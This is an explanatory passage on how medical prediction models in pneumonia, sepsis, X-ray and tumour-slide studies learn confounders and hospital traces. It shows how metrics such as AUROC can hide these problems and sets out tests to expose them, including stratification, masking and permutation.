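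The other curves revealed more problems. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death, which the researchers of the 1990s hadn't noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier and more aggressive care. The heart-rate curve had an odd shape because whoever built the database had entered heart rates between 40 and 120 as zero, the code for "normal or not measured".

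In a lecture, Caruana (2017) imagined a model trained on a million patients, with an AUROC of 0.95, and argued that it still isn't safe to use until a human expert can understand and edit it. That seems right, but experts will find only the errors that look wrong to them. Asthma stood out because the model showed it lowering risk. Suppose that patients with cancer also receive extra care, and that this halves their excess risk. The model would still show cancer raising risk, as every doctor expects, and nobody would see that the estimate was too low for a patient at home without that care.

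### Risk under present care and risk at home

The model gave a correct answer to a question that the doctor wasn't asking. It estimated the risk of death for a patient with features $x$ under the care that such patients received at the time. If $T$ is the treatment, and $Y=1$ means that the patient died, this risk is an average over treatments:

$$P(Y=1\mid x)=\sum_t P(T=t\mid x)\,P(Y=1\mid x,\,T=t).$$

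A doctor deciding whether to send the patient home needs a different quantity, $P(Y_{\text{home}}=1\mid x)$, which is the patient's risk if sent home, regardless of what doctors usually do with such patients. Statisticians call estimating this risk "prediction under intervention".

Suppose that 5% of asthma patients die with intensive care and 25% would die at home. In a test set with 400 asthma patients, about 20 will have died. A model that predicts a 5% risk for each of them looks excellent, while one that predicts 25%, the figure the doctor needs, appears five times too high. The dangerous prediction scores better on the held-out test because the test patients received the same care as the training patients.

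Cross-validation and a larger test set would not reveal the problem either, and external validation might not. The records already came from 78 hospitals, and data from another hospital would reveal the problem only if that hospital treated asthma patients differently. The asthma effect would also remain stable if the data were resampled, as in the PCS procedure.

Cooper and colleagues explicitly assumed that a patient with a very low risk of death in the hospital would also have a very low risk at home. They needed this assumption because every patient in the database was an inpatient. The ideal data would come from sending patients home or to the hospital at random, which they ruled out as unethical. They therefore called high accuracy probably "necessary, but insufficient" for a useful decision aid. The assumption fails for the asthma patients.

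### Sepsis scores and the doctors' own suspicions

Doctors' decisions changed the outcomes in the pneumonia records, and such decisions can also enter a model through its inputs. Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and it contributes to about one in three deaths in American hospitals. Prompt antibiotics and fluids save lives, so Epic Systems, which makes hospital records software, offers a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 20 minutes. The inputs to its first version included whether the patient had received antibiotics, which a doctor may have ordered because they already suspected sepsis.

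In *External validation of a widely implemented proprietary sepsis prediction model in hospitalized patients* (2021), Andrew Wong and colleagues tested that version at the University of Michigan's hospital. They found an AUROC of 0.63 when they counted only scores from before the onset of sepsis. The score often reached the alert threshold only after staff had given antibiotics or measured lactate, a blood test that doctors order when they suspect sepsis.

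Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) examined this timing in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. They used 77,582 stays at the same hospital, 3,766 of them with sepsis. For each stay, they took the highest score up to a chosen moment, then moved that moment earlier. In the strictest test, they counted only scores from before the patient met the formal definition of sepsis and before staff had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a lactate test or a blood culture.

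| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged stays that had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the definition | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Earlier evaluations stopped when the patient met the formal definition of sepsis. That cutoff isn't strict enough, because staff had already acted by then in 85% of the sepsis stays. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey of 153 clinicians who read descriptions of real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics seven hours before the patient met a widely used definition.

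The fall from 0.62 to 0.47 may not be entirely the effect of copying doctors, because earlier scores are also based on less information. The typical sepsis patient had 22 orders for tests and drugs on record at the first sign of treatment, and 79 by the time they met the definition of sepsis. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without doctors' orders. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, compared with a fall of 0.15 for the Epic model. Much of the Epic model's loss therefore probably comes from having to predict earlier, and a smaller part from the orders themselves. In either case, the Epic model did no better than guessing at the stage when an alert could have given staff new information.

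The figure of 0.87 may also be inflated. Patients with sepsis stayed a median of 268 hours, compared with 86 for the others, so the model had about three times as many chances to give a patient with sepsis a high score.

Epic replied, according to Becker's Hospital Review, that other organizations had studied the same model in use, with different workflows, and had published on its benefits for patients. Studies of patients' outcomes are the right kind of evidence for a claim of benefit, and an AUROC can't refute them. External results for the first version have ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026).

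Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital trains on its own data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) found AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92 across 227,091 stays in four health systems, along with many false alarms. But *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) explains that the new version still takes drugs and procedures as inputs, so its scores need the same breakdown by time before anyone credits it with early warning.

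### A harmful model that stays accurate

If hospitals had used the pneumonia model to send asthma patients home, people with low scores would have died and the AUROC would have fallen. Monitoring would have caught the fault, but only after the deaths. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a worse case, where a model harms patients and its AUROC rises.

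In their example, a medical center gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. Because of the side effects, it decides to treat only those likely to live longest. Researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumor grows. Patients with fast-growing tumors die sooner, so they lose the therapy, even though their tumors are the ones that respond to it.

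In an invented example, 1,000 patients have slow-growing tumors and 1,000 have fast-growing ones. In the slow group, 600 patients survive six months with or without radiotherapy. In the fast group, 400 survive with it and 200 without it. The model, trained on the old records, predicts 60% survival for the slow group and 40% for the fast group, and the center treats only patients whose predicted survival is above 50%.

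Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) derive in the paper's preprint that the AUROC of a model with only two possible scores is the average of two shares. Here these are the share of survivors with slow tumors and, among patients who died, the share with fast tumors.

| | Everyone treated | Model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors, slow tumors | 600 | 600 |
| Survivors, fast tumors | 400 | 200 |
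| Share of survivors with slow tumors | 60% | 75% |
| Share of the dead with fast tumors | 60% | 67% |
| AUROC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The model predicted that patients with fast-growing tumors would do badly, so the center withheld the treatment that helped them, and they did worse. This led to 200 more deaths and raised the model's AUROC by 0.11. A hospital that monitored only the AUROC would conclude that the model had improved.

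A useful model can also score poorly. Suppose that nobody receives a certain drug, and that 400 of 1,000 high-risk patients die, compared with 200 of 1,000 low-risk patients. A model that separates the two groups has an AUROC of 0.62. Doctors then use the model to give the drug to the high-risk group, and deaths there fall to 200. Both groups now have the same death rate, so the model's AUROC drops to 0.50, no better than chance, even though using it prevented 200 deaths.

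Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that success of this kind could explain weak results like those of Wong's team. That is unlikely at Michigan because Wong's study left out the stays in which the model could have triggered an alert, as Kamran and colleagues point out. The model performed similarly with and without those stays.

The change does show up in calibration, the agreement between predicted and actual rates. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicts 40% survival for the fast group and only 20% survive. But calibration also worsens when a model helps patients. In the drug example, the model predicts 400 deaths in the high-risk group and 200 occur. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model can be calibrated both before and after its introduction only if it changed no treatments or changed them only where treatment has no effect.

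People often refit a poorly calibrated model on recent records. In the radiotherapy example, that would make matters worse. The refitted model would predict 20% survival for the fast group, so its predictions would match the records again and the case for withholding treatment would look stronger. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) describes a similar danger with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. If a model gives stem-cell transplant patients less than a 10% chance of survival, and doctors therefore never offer them ECMO, no later record can show that improved machines would have saved some of them.

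The proofs cover a simple setting, with one yes-or-no feature and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. Van Amsterdam and colleagues used simulated data and didn't document a hospital where this happened. But in their simulations, ordinary treatment effects were enough to produce harmful models whose AUROC rose, sometimes by more than 0.1. Doctors do withhold treatment because of a forecast. In small-cell lung cancer, for instance, some prognostic scores are meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from overtreatment.

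Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend building models that predict the outcome under each possible treatment. That requires data from large randomized trials, or records that include every factor that influenced both the doctors' choices and the outcome. To find out whether a model helps patients, they would give it to some caregivers at random and not to others, then compare how the patients fare. In 1997, Cooper and colleagues proposed the same kind of trial for the pneumonia models.

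## Chest and knee X-rays: models that used traces of where the image was made

The pneumonia and sepsis models used information that hospital staff had recorded, so the staff's decisions could affect the data. An X-ray is a picture of the patient's body, but it also depends on the machine, how the technician positioned the patient and the software that stored the file. Hospitals differ in all of these and in how many of their patients are sick.

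### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. The researchers trained one neural network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. No patient's images appeared in both the training and test data, and the Indiana images were used only for external testing.

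| AUROC of the network trained on | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | Both combined | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Both single-hospital networks did worse at the other hospital than at their own, though neither did worse in Indiana by a statistically significant amount. The network trained on both hospitals had an AUROC of 0.931 on the combined test set, but only 0.733 and 0.805 on the two hospitals' images separately, about the same as the networks trained on one hospital alone.

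The difference comes from how the AUROC counts pairs. In roughly 74% of the pairs in the combined test set, the patient with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the patient without it is from the NIH. A rule that scores every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image gets all of these right. It gets the reverse pairs wrong, about 2% of the total, and ties on the remaining quarter, where both patients come from the same hospital. That gives an AUROC of about 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for a rule that used only each hospital's pneumonia rate and ignored the image. If the network also scored nearly every Mount Sinai image above nearly every NIH image, and ranked patients within each hospital as well as its separate AUROCs indicate, its combined AUROC would be about 0.93, which matches the measured result. A doctor at either hospital has to rank that hospital's own patients, so the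 lower figures for the separate hospitals matter there.

A network trained to identify which hospital an image came from was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. One clue was the metal token that technicians put in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side. Covering the token would not have been enough, because many other parts of the image also identified the hospital. When the researchers divided 100 NIH images into 49 regions each, an average of 36 regions per image were each sufficient to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

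To test whether the networks used this, Zech and colleagues built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, but the researchers varied how those cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUROC on both hospitals | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
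| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The internal score rose whenever the hospital became a better clue to the diagnosis, but the score on Indiana images never rose with it. This is stronger evidence than the first comparison, in which the hospitals also differed in other ways. Most Mount Sinai images came from inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana images came from outpatients. Mount Sinai's labels also counted pneumonia that a radiologist had mentioned only as a possibility. The Indiana scores are less certain than the internal ones because only 39 Indiana images showed pneumonia, so the apparent falls there could be partly due to chance.

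Training and testing at a single hospital doesn't remove the problem. Another network identified whether portable X-rays from Mount Sinai came from the emergency department or an inpatient ward, and made no errors on 6,254 images. The two locations used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's files had inverted colors, which the researchers noticed only when they inspected the images afterwards. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%).

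*Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* shows how much a model's score can depend on such differences. Using the study's 17,587 X-rays, networks could identify the scanner model with an AUROC of 1.00 and hip fractures with an AUROC of 0.78. The fracture AUROC fell to 0.67 on a test set where fracture risk was balanced across patient traits. When the risk was also balanced across hospital process features, such as the scanner and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority, the AUROC was 0.52, no better than guessing.

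### COVID-19 images from two sources

In 2020 several widely cited projects reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) notes that many of these projects took their positive images from one set of sources and their negative images from another. Any systematic difference between the sources therefore coincided with the diagnosis.

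The researchers rebuilt a data set of this kind. They took 408 positive images from an online collection made up largely of figures cropped from scientific papers, and 112,120 negative images from the NIH archive that Zech's team used. They also built a second data set, which they expected to be cleaner, with 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative images from one region of Spain. A single team had published both Spanish collections, but the positive images came from several hospitals and the negative ones from one hospital in earlier years.

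DeGrave's 2024 thesis, *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, describes the work at greater length. It reports that a network trained on the first data set had an AUROC of 0.992 on held-out images from that set and 0.76 on the Spanish images. A network trained on the Spanish images scored 0.995 on held-out Spanish images and 0.70 on the first data set. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, so each network lost about half or more of its advantage over guessing.

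The team tested other explanations for the fall. Nine more network designs, including three that other groups had built for COVID-19, had the same problem, and so did a much simpler logistic regression. The Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some infected patients might have had normal-looking lungs. But the gap remained when the researchers counted only images in which a radiologist had noted signs of the disease.

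They then looked for the features involved using saliency maps, which have limits of their own. A saliency map colors each part of an image by how much it affects the network's output. Some maps highlighted the lungs, but many highlighted the letters that mark left and right, arrows remaining from published figures, the edges of the image or the position of the shoulders.

For a second kind of evidence, the researchers generated counterfactual images, versions of a patient's X-ray altered to look as if the diagnosis were the opposite. They trained one network to redraw negative images as positive ones and another to distinguish the redrawn images from real positives. They also trained a network to turn each redrawn image back into the original, which discouraged unnecessary changes. The redrawn images had cloudier lungs, a genuine sign of COVID-19, but they often also had different text markers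 and different brightness along the borders.

This method finds differences between the two groups of images, whether or not a particular diagnostic network uses them. The researchers therefore gave the redrawn images to their original networks, which reliably changed their diagnoses. The networks must have relied mostly on features that the redrawing changed, although this doesn't show how much each feature contributed.

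Editing the images directly showed more clearly how individual features affected the model's estimates. When the team swapped the text markers between a positive and a negative image, the estimated probability of COVID-19 for the negative patient rose from about one in a million to about one half. Swapping the markers had a significantly larger effect than a baseline of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size. Moving a negative patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image also raised the estimate. DeGrave reports that both effects also appeared in a random sample of images.

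The researchers removed one trace, the text markers, by cropping every image to its central 75%, and then retrained the networks. Performance on outside data didn't improve. DeGrave's explanation is that the images held many redundant shortcuts, so a network that lost one could use another.

### Shortcuts that an external test shares

The COVID-19 networks failed an external test, but DeGrave and colleagues warn that another faulty model could pass one. The scanner-mark rule, for example, would pass at a hospital with the same scanners. In both of their data sets, men made up a larger share of positive patients than of negative ones, and some differences in positioning between positive and negative images were also the same. Networks the team trained to identify a patient's sex from the X-ray did well on both internal and external images. A COVID-19 network could therefore use sex or positioning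 to improve its predictions on both data sets.

Suppose that 60% of the positive patients and 40% of the negative patients are men, both in a model's own held-out data and in the outside data. A model that detects only sex has an AUROC of 0.60 on both, so looking only for a drop between the two scores would not reveal the problem. Sex may be a real risk factor, but the doctor already knows the patient's sex without an X-ray.

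DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from genuine signs of COVID-19, since about half of it disappeared on outside data and shared shortcuts probably supplied part of the rest. The inference is reasonable, but they didn't measure how much the shared shortcuts contributed. A network can identify a patient's sex from an X-ray, so that information is available, but the COVID-19 networks may have made little use of it.

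Some shortcuts are common to many hospitals because they come from standard medical practice. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, which is often easier to see on an X-ray than the collapse. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier network that had an AUROC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without them. A new patient in the emergency department has no drain yet, so the lower figure is closer to how well the network would perform there. Testing at a second hospital might not reveal the network's reliance on drains if treated patients there also have them. Zech and colleagues gave the same warning about portable scanners, which staff use for sicker patients.

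Better data collection helped with COVID-19. DeGrave's team assembled a third data set, with positive and negative images from the same Spanish hospitals over the same period. It had about a twentieth as many images as the earlier Spanish set, but a network trained on it had an AUROC of 0.80 on the outside images from papers and the NIH, compared with 0.70 before. The positive and negative outside images still came from different sources, so 0.80 isn't a reliable measure of how well the network detects disease.

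*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* also found that curation matters. It used networks that each look for one kind of shortcut. Sharpness and contrast could separate positive from negative images in an early open COVID-19 collection, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated. Those three could still contain other kinds of shortcuts.

### Knees, beans and beer

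In a 2024 paper in *Scientific Reports*, Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling of Dartmouth Health deliberately trained networks to predict outcomes that a knee X-ray shouldn't reveal. They used more than 25,000 knee X-rays of 4,789 patients at five sites, from an arthritis study that had also asked the patients about their diets. According to the paper, as quoted in Witherspoon's *Beer, beans, and medicine* (2025), the networks predicted which patients avoided refried beans with an AUROC of 0.63 and which avoided beer with an AUROC of 0.73. The second figure is about what Zech's pooled network achieved for pneumonia on NIH images.

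Beans leave no known mark on the knee, and with this many patients the result is unlikely to be chance, so the networks must have used something else in the images that correlates with diet. An obvious candidate is the clinical center where the X-ray was taken. In a separate paper on the same collection, *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) identified the center from the X-ray with more than 95% accuracy and found that patients and their outcomes differed considerably between centers. If people near one center drink less beer, a network that recognizes the center can use it to predict who avoids beer.

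Hill's team tried to remove such clues, with only marginal success. In Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, Hill explains that a network prevented from learning one clue will learn another that it had not used before. The team's networks could also learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken.

The experiment shows that an above-chance score on held-out images doesn't establish that the body part contains a sign of the outcome. This matters most when researchers claim to have found a new sign of disease that radiologists can't see, because nobody can check the claim by looking at the images.

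The experiment doesn't show that a network trained on the same X-rays to detect arthritis would use the site or the year. The paper acknowledges this in a passage quoted by Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*, which says the results establish only the potential for it. Part of the 0.73 may also come from real features of the patients' bodies rather than from the equipment. *RoentMod*, a paper on editing synthetic chest X-rays to expose shortcuts, notes that networks can estimate age, sex and body size from medical images, and all three could be related to beer drinking.

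An implausible-outcome test also depends on what people find plausible. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* reports that networks could identify patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays and did well on outside data too. The researchers couldn't trace this result to the obvious confounders. Body-mass index alone, for example, predicted race with an AUROC of only 0.55, and within groups of similar body-mass index the networks still scored between 0.92 and 0.99. Someone who had chosen race as an outcome that X-rays can't reveal would have struggled to tell whether the data or that assumption was at fault.

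A score near 0.5 would also be weak reassurance. If bean eating were equally common at all five sites, a network couldn't use the site to predict it, but might still use the site to predict arthritis. The test works best when the implausible outcome varies across sites and scanners in the same way as the real one.

### X-rays with the lungs removed

In a masking test, researchers remove the part of an image that a doctor would examine, then check whether a network can still make the diagnosis. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, did this with 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, the Spanish archive that supplied DeGrave's negative images. They tested for five conditions, including pneumonia, an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs. They trained separate networks on full images, on images with the lungs blacked out and on images showing only the lungs. Because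 blacking out the lungs leaves their outline visible, they also blacked out a rectangle around the lungs.

Even with the rectangle removed, the networks had an AUROC of at least 0.74 for every condition, with the lowest for pneumonia. A simple model given only the patient's birth year, sex and X-ray beam direction reached 0.60 for pneumonia, so those three facts don't account for the result. Networks trained on full images also did better when the researchers hid the lungs than when they showed only the lungs.

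Some conditions can be visible outside the lungs, so the team asked a radiology resident with five years of experience to examine a sample of the masked images. The resident found two of the 35 cases of disease in images without lungs. One was an enlarged heart, which was visible because the mask covered only the lungs. On images from the NIH archive, the networks trained without lungs scored between 0.51 and 0.63, which suggests that most of what they had learned was specific to PadChest.

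The two ways of using masks support different conclusions. If a network trained on images without lungs predicts well, the rest of the image contains usable information, but a network trained on full images might not use it. Testing the full-image network on masked images comes closer to showing what it uses. However, the network may fail that test only because lungs on a black background look unlike anything in its training data.

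Masking can also miss a shortcut inside the right region. Sourget and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,345 photographs of the retina. Doctors look for glaucoma in the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. Networks trained without the disc had an AUROC of 0.58 or 0.44, depending on the mask, and one trained on the disc alone had an AUROC of 0.78, which is the pattern one would hope for. But when the team slightly enlarged the visible area around the disc in the glaucoma images only, the disc-only network's AUROC rose to 1.0. It was apparently responding to the size of the disc, which isn't a sign of glaucoma on its own.

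### Large medical image models

Many developers now start from a foundation model, a large network that someone else has trained on a broad collection of images, and fit a small classifier on top of it. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a 2026 paper on tools for detecting shortcuts, warns that any shortcut in the foundation model can spread to many diagnostic tasks.

Models still pick up these traces. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 public models by checking which images each one treated as similar. On chest X-rays, the models' agreement depended more on the source data set and the view direction than on the medical findings.

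It is harder to establish whether a diagnosis depends on such traces. Pedersen and colleagues fitted classifiers to MedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and reports, to detect collapsed lungs. The AUROC was 0.840 for images with drains and 0.812 for images without them, a much smaller gap than in the earlier network. They saw signs of shortcuts in how the model's confidence changed from layer to layer. However, for the images without a collapsed lung, an automatic system had labeled whether a drain was present, and it had missed a drain in three of the five images they inspected. Because the labels are so unreliable, the small gap is only weak evidence for or against the model's reliance on drains.

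*Shortcut or Overlap?* (2026) examines the same difficulty with patients' ages. When researchers erased information about age from foundation models' representations of chest X-rays, the models became worse at detecting an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs. Most of this loss, which looks like reliance on age as a shortcut, disappeared when the researchers compared sick and healthy patients of the same age. How much information about age a model contained also didn't predict how much it relied on age, and the same may be true of information about scanners.

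Matching patients can also reveal dependence that an ordinary test misses. *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025) used doctors' notes from before the X-ray to estimate how likely each patient was to have a given finding. The models did worse when tested on patients with about the same estimated likelihood. Part of their original score had therefore come from separating patients whom the notes already distinguished.

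## Tumour slides: predicting one mutation from its correlates

The X-ray networks could use traces of the hospital, which have nothing to do with disease. A model that examines tumour slides can rely on a real feature of the disease and still be wrong about the fact a doctor needs.

Hospitals routinely cut thin slices from tumours that surgeons have removed and stain them with two dyes, haematoxylin and eosin, so that a pathologist can study the tissue under a microscope. But the choice of drug often depends on biomarkers, molecular features such as a mutation in one gene, which require separate tests. Popa, Șiancu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction of Molecular Alterations in Colorectal Cancer*, note that these tests can be slow and expensive, use up tissue and aren't available everywhere. A model that inferred the biomarkers from a scan of the existing slide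 would avoid most of these problems.

The idea is plausible because some molecular changes alter how tissue looks. Tumors with microsatellite instability can no longer repair certain copying errors in their DNA, so they accumulate mutations. In the bowel, these tumors often contain many immune cells and a lot of mucus, and pathologists learned to suspect the condition from the slide long before anyone trained a network to detect it.

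A scanned slide is very large, so most models divide it into small tiles and learn how much weight to give each one. The training label applies to the whole slide and doesn't indicate which cells show the mutation, or whether any do. The model can therefore use anything that differs between slides with the mutation and slides without it.

In *Generalizable biomarker prediction from cancer pathology slides with self-supervised deep learning*, Niehues, Quirke and colleagues (2023) trained models on slides from a British trial of bowel cancer patients and tested them on further British patients and a German group. BRAF in the table is a gene that helps control cell growth. The last column comes from a model given no slides, only each British patient's age, sex and tumor location.

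| AUROC for | Slides, British patients | Slides, German patients | Age, sex and location only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsatellite instability | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| BRAF mutation | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

Niehues and colleagues called the results for both biomarkers clinical-grade. Later work supports this for instability. *Next-Generation Biomarkers and Artificial Intelligence in Colorectal Cancer* cites a pooled analysis of 30 studies with an AUROC of 0.94, and European regulators had already approved a commercial model in 2022. The BRAF model also passed its external validation, where its AUROC fell by only 0.01 on German data, but it did only slightly better than a model given no tumor images.

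### How instability can stand in for BRAF

Tumors with a BRAF mutation are more likely to have instability, and vice versa. An invented group of 1,000 bowel tumors shows how this affects a model's score.

| | BRAF mutation | No BRAF mutation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instability | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| No instability | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Take a rule that detects instability perfectly and knows nothing else about BRAF. It gives all 200 unstable tumors the same high score and the other 800 the same low score. To find its AUROC for BRAF, pair each of the 140 mutated tumors with each of the 860 others, which makes 120,400 pairs. The rule ranks a pair correctly when the mutated tumor is unstable and the other is stable, which happens in 100 × 760 = 76,000 pairs. It ranks 40 × 100 = 4,000 pairs the wrong way round. The remaining 40,400 pairs are ties and count as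 half:

$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{76{,}000+\tfrac{1}{2}\times 40{,}400}{120{,}400}\approx 0.80.$$

Within each group, every tumour has the same score, so the AUROC is 0.50 and the rule cannot distinguish tumours with the mutation from those without it.

About two-thirds of the pairs compare an unstable tumor with a stable one, so the overall score mostly measures how well a model detects instability. A better model might also recognize some true signs of BRAF mutation and reach an AUROC of 0.70 within each group, while still ranking every unstable tumor above every stable one. This improvement of 0.20 within each group would raise the overall AUROC by only 0.07, to 0.87.

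The association is stronger in real tumors. *State-Aware Interaction MIL for Rare Joint Molecular Phenotype Prediction in Colorectal Cancer* (Raju and Bameta, 2026) gives counts for 443 patients in The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection of tumor data. Thirty tumors had both instability and the BRAF mutation, 27 had only instability, 11 had only the mutation and 375 had neither. By the same arithmetic, a perfect test for instability would predict the BRAF mutation in these patients with an AUROC of 0.83. The 2023 slide model scored 0.82 on its British patients.

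External validation can mislead in either direction here, because the instability rule's AUROC can change while the rule detects the same thing. If BRAF mutations occurred in only 10% of the unstable tumors at a second hospital, and still in 5% of the stable ones, the AUROC would fall from 0.80 to 0.57. If the rates were 80% and 2%, it would rise to 0.93.

### Dependence tests, stratified evaluation and permutation

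*Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images* (Dawood and colleagues, *Nature Biomedical Engineering*, March 2026) examined how widespread this problem is, using data from 8,221 patients with breast, bowel, lung or endometrial cancer. It used several kinds of model, including one that weights tiles by importance and one that treats the slide as a network of connected regions.

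The researchers first used odds ratios to look for codependent biomarkers in each group of patients. In the invented example, the odds of a BRAF mutation are 100 to 100 among unstable tumors and 40 to 760 among stable ones, so the odds ratio is 19. A ratio of 1 means no association, and a ratio below 1 means that the two tend not to occur together. For Raju and Bameta's tumors, the odds ratio is about 38.

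An odds ratio can be far from 1 by chance, so the researchers also used Fisher's exact test. It keeps the table's totals fixed and calculates how often unrelated biomarkers would produce a table at least as lopsided as the real one. If BRAF mutation and instability were unrelated, about five of Raju and Bameta's 443 tumors would be expected to have both; 30 did. Testing many pairs also produces false alarms. Twenty biomarkers form 190 pairs, and at the usual 5% threshold nine or ten would look related even if none were. The researchers therefore controlled the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the pairs they declared related.

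For each biomarker that a model predicted, the team then stratified the tumors by each related biomarker and clinical feature and measured the AUROC separately at each value. A BRAF model, for example, got one score among unstable tumors and another among stable ones. The clinical features included the tumor's grade (a pathologist's rating of how abnormal the tissue looks) and its mutational burden (the number of mutations in its DNA).

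The last part was permutation testing, with the AUROC as the test statistic. A permutation test shuffles some of the data to destroy one particular relationship and checks whether the result changes by more than chance would explain. A version that suits the invented tumors keeps each tumor's score fixed and shuffles the BRAF labels among the unstable tumors, then separately among the stable ones. The first group still has 100 mutations and the second still has 40, so this keeps the link between BRAF and instability but removes any other link between the score and BRAF. The test repeats the shuffle 1,000 times and computes the overall AUROC each time.

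The rule that detects only instability has an AUROC of 0.80 on every shuffle, the same as on the real labels, so it has no information about BRAF beyond instability. The better model would score between 0.77 and 0.82 on about 95% of the shuffles. Its score of 0.87 on the real labels is well above that range, which is good evidence that it has found something beyond instability. An ordinary permutation test, which shuffles all 1,000 labels together, would compare both models with 0.50, and both would look impressive.

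Even when done well, stratified evaluation detects only known confounders, as Steiner, Arango-Argoty and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Are Multimodal Predictions Biologically Supported?* It also quickly leaves too few patients in each group to measure. Only 11 of Raju and Bameta's 443 tumors had a BRAF mutation without instability, and dividing those by grade would make the groups smaller still.

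### The largest falls in performance

In breast cancer, one model predicted mutations in TP53, a gene that normally stops damaged cells from multiplying, with an AUROC of 0.84 across all tumor grades. When Dawood and colleagues trained a separate model for each grade, the AUROC was about 0.73. For the estrogen receptor, a protein that indicates whether hormone treatment is likely to work, the AUROC among White patients was 0.85 overall and 0.66 for grade 1 tumors.

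The fall for TP53 may be partly because a model trained on one grade has fewer slides to learn from. Also, like the networks trained on masked X-rays, the retrained models show what information the slides contain, not what the original model used.

In endometrial cancer, a model trained on TCGA patients to predict TP53 mutations had an AUROC of 0.70 on TCGA's high-grade tumors but only 0.36, worse than guessing, on high-grade tumors from a second collection, CPTAC. The researchers attribute the fall to grade, because TP53 mutations were more common in high-grade tumors in TCGA and less common in them in CPTAC.

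That can't be the whole explanation, because both scores come only from high-grade tumors. A model that used nothing but the grade would have scored 0.50 on each. The model may have responded to finer differences in how abnormal the cells looked, or to some other mutation whose link with TP53 also changed. If the second group was small, chance could have contributed too.

### A pathologist's grade as the baseline

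A stratified score shows whether a model has information beyond one related factor. Comparing the model with a simple baseline shows whether that information adds much to what the hospital already knows. As a baseline, Dawood and colleagues built models that used only the pathologist's grade. According to the University of Warwick's press release for the study, *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology*, grade alone gave accuracy scores of around 75% on certain tasks, compared with just over 80% for the AI systems.

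If those figures are AUROCs, as the study's other scores are, grade alone achieves about five-sixths of the AI's advantage over guessing. Similar scores don't prove that the AI models use grade, and The Pathologist's *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions?* (2026) reports only that the grade models sometimes came close. But they do make a score of 80% weaker evidence that a model has learned more than grade. Kim Branson of the drug company GSK, a co-author of the study, said "we've just automated a shortcut" if a model adds no information to the grade.

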